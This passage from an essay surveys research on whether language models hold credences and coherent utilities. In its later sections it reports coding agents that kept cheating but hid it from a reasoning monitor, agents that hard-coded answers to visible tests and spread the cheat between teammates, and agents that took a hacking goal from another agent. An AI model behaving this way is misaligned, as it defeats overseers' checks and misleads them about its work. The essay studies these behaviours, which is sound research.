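Goals and beliefs can both be written as probability distributions, as in active inference, but they are still different kinds of state because they have opposite directions of fit. An active inference agent changes its beliefs when an observation surprises it, and changes its actions when it expects observations that don't fit its goal.

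### Do language models have credences?

A language model produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities are about text, so a probability of 0.75 for the word "true" isn't necessarily a credence of 0.75 in a claim. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street 2024) argues that researchers who ascribe credences to models mean this literally, and that models may well have them, but that the evidence was inconclusive at the time. Functionalist arguments that language agents have beliefs don't settle whether they have credences, because a sentence in a memory file needn't come with a degree of confidence.

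Keeling and Street discuss three ways of measuring a model's confidence, and researchers also use a fourth, the model's choices.

| Method | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | The model replies "75 per cent" | It may reply differently next time |
| Ask the same question many times | It gives the same answer in 95 of 100 trials | The result depends on the user's settings |
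| Read the probabilities of words | "True" has a probability of 0.75 | These belong to words and not to claims |
| Observe choices | It accepts a bet at given odds | The choice also depends on what it is trying to achieve |

The main setting is the temperature, which controls how varied the model's text is. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at the usual temperature of 1, the first answer's probability rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which developers trained the model. That seems sensible, but it doesn't make the resulting probability a measure of confidence in a claim. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that ordinary training doesn't require the probability of an answer to match how often it is right.

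The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer can differ from the confidence it states. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". He measured how often a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is chance. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the figure was 62 to 80 per cent for word probabilities and only 53 to 65 for ratings on a labelled scale. But the ratings were better at predicting which answers the models would give to the user, typically by 13 percentage points. The ratings of four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Stated confidence may therefore be closer to outright belief, a readiness to rely on an answer, than to a credence.

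An agent's decisions should also depend on both its credence and the stakes. If a right answer earns one point and silence earns nothing, an agent that is 10 per cent confident should answer when a mistake loses 0.1 points, but when a mistake loses 100 points it should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that neither models' stated confidence nor their decisions to answer changed significantly across this range of penalties. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed from those its choices implied. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites similar contradictions when models bet on prediction markets or decide whether to use a tool.

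In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability were the model's whole belief, the decision would provide no further evidence about whether the patient was ill. The decisions did provide further evidence, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information, but the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

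Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases involving kidney disease, the party game Werewolf or the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of responses correctly. In the best models, the probability stated in reply to one question was enough to achieve over 90 per cent of this predictive success.

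They also presented decisions with the same threshold for acting, a probability of one third, in different ways: as a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, as a diagnosis in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as an explicit instruction to use that threshold. The strongest models came close to using it each time, whereas weaker ones often needed more confidence to place a bet. This is good evidence that stated probabilities and choices now largely agree in the best models, at least for one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no question.

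But stated numbers can guide choices and still break the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges. One response gave 40 per cent to one range, 38.33 per cent to the next and 81.67 per cent to the two combined. Anyone who could bet at these prices would be guaranteed a profit by buying bets on the separate ranges and selling a bet on the combination. The average guaranteed profit varied from 0.2 per cent of the total stake for the most coherent model to 20 per cent for the least, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold.

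Andrews and Sarkar normally asked each question in a new session. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found frequent inconsistencies between conversations, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. However, the models updated badly when they did not reason first, even in a simple setting where the researchers could calculate the exact answer.

Some researchers look for beliefs inside the model instead. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's apparent beliefs about a small grid from its internal activity and estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. They calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. In three cases, the model correctly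 reported that a wall blocked its path but still moved into it. The averages are less convincing than these cases because the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning.

It is also unclear whether a credence belongs to a model or to one conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Some of a model's confidence therefore seems to form during the conversation, much as a person's does when they think a question through.

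A model may also give consistent answers without having settled on a belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses a target. If the model starts with a dog and switches to a wolf after giving answers that are true of both, its answers won't contradict each other. To detect the change, researchers have to check which target the model favours after each answer.

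## How well the model fits present AI systems

Researchers can offer a language model the same choice many times in separate conversations, so its earlier answers can't influence later ones. Nobody can do this with a person, so language models are convenient subjects for revealed preference theory. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether a utility function can describe an AI system's preferences. A utility function largely can describe the preferences of large models answering simple questions. It is harder to show that the same function describes what a model does when carrying out a task.

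### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They gave each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

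Because the answers varied, they treated the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest.

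The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models were also more decisive, and the largest had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. Simple probes could estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

Expected utility theory also requires the utility of a lottery to equal the average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election. Larger models also valued some states roughly in proportion to how likely those states were to lead to good outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion.

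The utilities predicted free-form answers less well. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if someone asks directly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates from curves of the form

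U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. On such a curve, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds only as much utility as saving two people instead of one. The curves fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, but it would be risky to assume that GPT-4o would follow them if it had to allocate real medical supplies.

### Wording and order

If a model's answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question, the utilities would reflect the wording as much as the model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and different labels for the options. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. They also changed little when the question followed a long extract from a software project.

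In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. They too found that each model's most probable answers were stable, and that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. But the models' preferences had little in common, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities converge as models grow. The two studies asked about very different things, so both results may be right.

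The order of the options has a clearer effect. When a model has no strong preference, it may choose "A" every time, whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts the same pattern as incoherence when it produces cycles. One could test for indifference by slightly improving the outcome labelled "B", since an indifferent agent should then switch to it.

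Rewording can also make a question more concrete. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general questions with their answers to specific cases. For example, a model is asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what it would do if it controlled a trolley heading towards five people. *Alignment Revisited* calls the second answer a revealed preference, but Wang and colleagues object that the case is still hypothetical. Different answers to the two questions would be evidence against a ranking based only on the number of deaths. But a theorist could add who causes the deaths to the description of the outcome, much as the flatmate added the meeting to the description of coffee and tea.

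### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether fitted preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

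As a version becomes more attractive, the model should choose it over a given rival at least as often. On average across 16 model configurations, this held for all seven versions in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The table gives the figures for models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
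| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. Reasoning improved consistency in every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Consistency was also much lower on the subjects of religion and personal freedom than on the protection of life and species.

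The test is strict because one small dip among seven results counts as a failure. Most results still rose overall, and the version helped to predict a model's choices. The test is also lenient in one respect, since a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed relatively little between versions. The scores are therefore better evidence of inconsistency in general than of which model is most coherent.

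The models could identify the better version of an outcome. When they compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to explain large reversals as random variation in utility. Suppose a model draws a utility for each outcome whenever it answers, and version 5 comes out above version 4 in 97 per cent of draws. Then version 5 must beat any rival that version 4 beats, except in the other 3 per cent of draws, so its probability of beating that rival can be at most 3 percentage points lower than version 4's. A larger real drop would mean that the utility of an outcome depends on what the model is comparing it with. A theorist can allow for this, but must then specify how utility depends on the comparison, or the utilities can't be used to predict new choices.

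### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose, so that the choices had consequences. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a task a set number of times or twice that number. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required outputs of the same length, models usually chose the smaller number more often for the tedious tasks. This difference was larger in more capable models.

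In another experiment, AI models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In the researchers' statistical model, such a question has about a 14 per cent chance of being chosen over one that is otherwise equally attractive.

Models also preferred questions that resembled their own free writing. When the researchers let them write about anything, 336 of 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. The researchers then wrote 20 questions to elicit this kind of text, and nearly every model preferred them to real questions from Quora. This is better evidence of a stable preference than questionnaire answers, because behaviour in one setting predicted choices in another. The pattern changed when the models had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4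 read astronomy news.

A utility function over tasks can represent all of these preferences if it includes the tools available, but it doesn't explain why models have them. It is also uncertain whether more capable models are more coherent in such choices. When models chose among questions, preference cycles became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was still −0.60 without the models that most favoured one position. For occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

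### Offering a model what it prefers

If an agent wants something, it should usually work harder when good work would bring it about. Suppose extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning a prize by Δ. The effort is worthwhile if

Δ · [u(win) − u(lose)] > cost of the effort

so a more valuable prize should never reduce effort and should sometimes increase it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three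 other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort or no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. It is hard to defend the fitted utilities by saying that the models were already doing their best, because asking for effort helped so much. Utilities have no natural zero, so even a low-ranked outcome could be worth full effort, but that wouldn't explain why highly ranked outcomes produced no better work than offering nothing.

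A better reply is that the models may not have believed the offer. If a model thinks the sponsor is almost certain to fund nothing, expected utility theory predicts no extra effort. Disbelief makes it harder to explain why the models did worse work for harmful causes. But developers train models not to assist with harm, and that training may apply even when a model considers the cause fictional. An experimenter could test whether the models disbelieved the offer by asking them how likely the funding is, or by letting them see earlier winners receive it.

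Even so, the result is a problem for treating the fitted utilities as desires. On a functionalist account, a desire affects planning and effort as well as answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman found a ranking that affects only the answers. Someone who holds the choice-pattern view can still call the ranking a preference, but has to include choices about effort in the pattern, and the fitted function doesn't cover those.

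### Preferences that models state and act on

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from medical decisions rather than invented prizes. They asked models for the probability p that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the penalty that each model's choices implied for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral.

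Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If p is the model's probability that the patient has the illness, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. The model should therefore rule out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. If a model acted differently at the same probabilities, its choices would imply different losses or be inconsistent.

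The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, made decisions that were fairly consistent with some set of costs. But when the researchers asked the models to describe those costs, their descriptions didn't match their decisions well. The models also didn't reliably adopt new costs specified in a prompt. Newer models may do this better, since Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models they tested came close to following an explicit threshold.

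Expected utility theory doesn't require agents to know their own utilities, so an AI model can describe itself poorly and still fit the theory. However, a mismatch between the model's description and its utilities would matter to anyone who hoped to learn its goals by asking it. According to folk psychology, people can usually say roughly what they are trying to do, although they are sometimes wrong.

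A richer choice model can allow for mistakes in carrying out a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and features of decision-making to a language model's answers, then uses them to predict its choices in games. Even in the final round, when the language model had no later rounds to plan for, the predictions were wrong about some outcomes, most consistently about how much money it would win for itself. Allowing for mistakes was therefore not enough to make the preferences fitted to its answers reliably predict its behavior in the games.

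### Using one's abilities towards a goal

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring a model's abilities on parts of the task. They define its goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

where R is the model's actual score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. Earlier measures compared behaviour with a goal but mostly didn't allow for differences in ability.

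In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a random pair averages 15 centimetres. The score is the model's gain over that average divided by the gain it would make if it fully used its abilities. If a model averages 16.8 centimetres but could average 17.4, it scores 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

Each AI model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement of a 10-centimetre block was typically off by about a centimetre. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the error to about a quarter of a centimetre. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued the task without taking any.

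An agent that cared only about the tower would have measured more. A theorist can add a penalty for each measurement, since developers may have trained models to finish quickly. This could also explain why models measured less in the larger task, where small errors don't always change which blocks are best. But most models built worse towers than they could have, so the theorist must suppose that they cared more about speed than about the goal in the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed. If the penalty is fixed, the theorist must also explain how this encouragement changed the trade-off.

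Everitt and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between ability and effort is still useful for newer models. Arghal and colleagues, whose model picked up a useless key, also tested ability first. The model's behaviour stayed consistent when they transformed the grid without making it harder, but it did worse on harder grids.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether agents keep their goals over a long task by making a 15-block tower fall down during construction and recording whether the model tried again. The models that scored well elsewhere tended to rebuild it, apart from the Gemini models. In another task, random mistakes and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted the work, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still used nearly all of their abilities. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed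 them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for over 100,000 tokens, but all the models drifted from their goal to some extent.

If an agent's utility function were fixed, its goals would not drift. A theorist can let utilities depend on everything the agent has read, but must then explain why irrelevant text changes the agent's goals. An intention in Bratman's sense would resist such changes, so for some purposes measuring drift is a better test of commitment than fitting a utility function.

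### Why the reward need not become the goal

Developers often train agents by rewarding them, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward isn't necessarily the agent's utility function, because the agent doesn't need to represent the reward, and rewards can't select between two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar case the same year. An agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and learnt to follow an expert that knew the order. When a different partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the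 agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't. A rational choice model that uses the training reward as the utility function predicts the wrong behaviour. A model that assigns utility to reaching the end of the level predicts the behaviour much better, so the experiments don't refute expected utility theory. They also leave some doubt about what the agent believes, since the CoinRun agent might want the coin and wrongly believe that it is always at the end. Researchers could test this by varying what the agent sees on the way and checking whether any evidence about the coin's position affects its route.

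*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised language-model coding agents if a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. The designers wanted honest work, but undetected cheating earned just as much reward.

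Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in training. For example, users often want help with tedious tasks, but models tend to choose less of that work. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't compare the models with versions from before the later stages of training, but it is still a good reason to measure an agent's preferences separately from its reward.

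### Where an agent's goals come from

A language agent's goal usually comes directly from an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues represented this by letting the reward depend on the latest instruction, but Everitt and colleagues found that agents may pursue an instructed goal only partially.

Training also gives a model a character, including tendencies to be helpful or to avoid harm, which affects how it follows instructions. Developers can alter these tendencies directly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open-ended questions on which it chose its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30 per cent. The training changed the model's preferences but did not make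 it act on them more often.

Agents can also take goals from one another. Levine describes a case from July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Predicting those agents' behaviour from a utility function would have required knowing which messages they would accept as instructions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

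Vaid's experiments test whether a single preference ordering describes an agent both when it works alone and when it works in a team. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. If they couldn't complete the task, they were to stop and explain why.

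Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The table combines results from several of them, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
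| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A fixed ranking of "obey the rule and fail the test" and "break the rule and pass" predicts the same choice in every row. A defender of rational choice models can reply that the agent's beliefs change while its preferences stay the same. Suppose cheating is 1 point better than obeying if the team permits cheating and 4 points worse otherwise. An agent that believes with probability q that the team permits cheating should cheat if q − 4(1 − q) > 0, that is, if q > 0.8. An "accepted" label could raise q above 0.8.

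Some of the results fit this explanation well. Agents often cited the system's acceptance of a cheat in their written reasoning. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. After the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The model doesn't fit the results for rejected cheats. Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected is evidence that the team forbids cheating, so an agent that sees this should be less likely to cheat than one that has seen nothing, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's work also shows the agent how to cheat. In a separate test, showing lone agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. A rational choice model can account for this effect by adding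 cheating to the agent's list of options once the agent has seen how to do it, but expected utility theory takes that list as given.

The change could also last beyond the first problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the record of teammates' work was now empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 per cent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The agents may have kept a belief about what the team permits, or adopted a new goal of passing the tests by any means. Telling them clearly before the second problem that the new team forbids cheating would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should change the belief but not the goal.

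Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second programming problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

How well the model fits also depends on the AI system. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A simple ranking of obeying the rule above passing the test was enough to describe its behavior. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so models from the same developer don't necessarily behave alike.

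Dietrich and List's reason-based theory suits GPT-5.6 Luna better. Obeying the rule might motivate the agent when it works alone but matter much less after the team has accepted a cheat, while passing the test motivates it throughout. The theory would also predict that if two ways of cheating differ only in how much code they need, the agent's ranking of them won't change when the rule stops motivating it. But someone still has to discover which circumstances change the agent's motives. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only when it was working alone would conclude that it nearly always puts the rule first.
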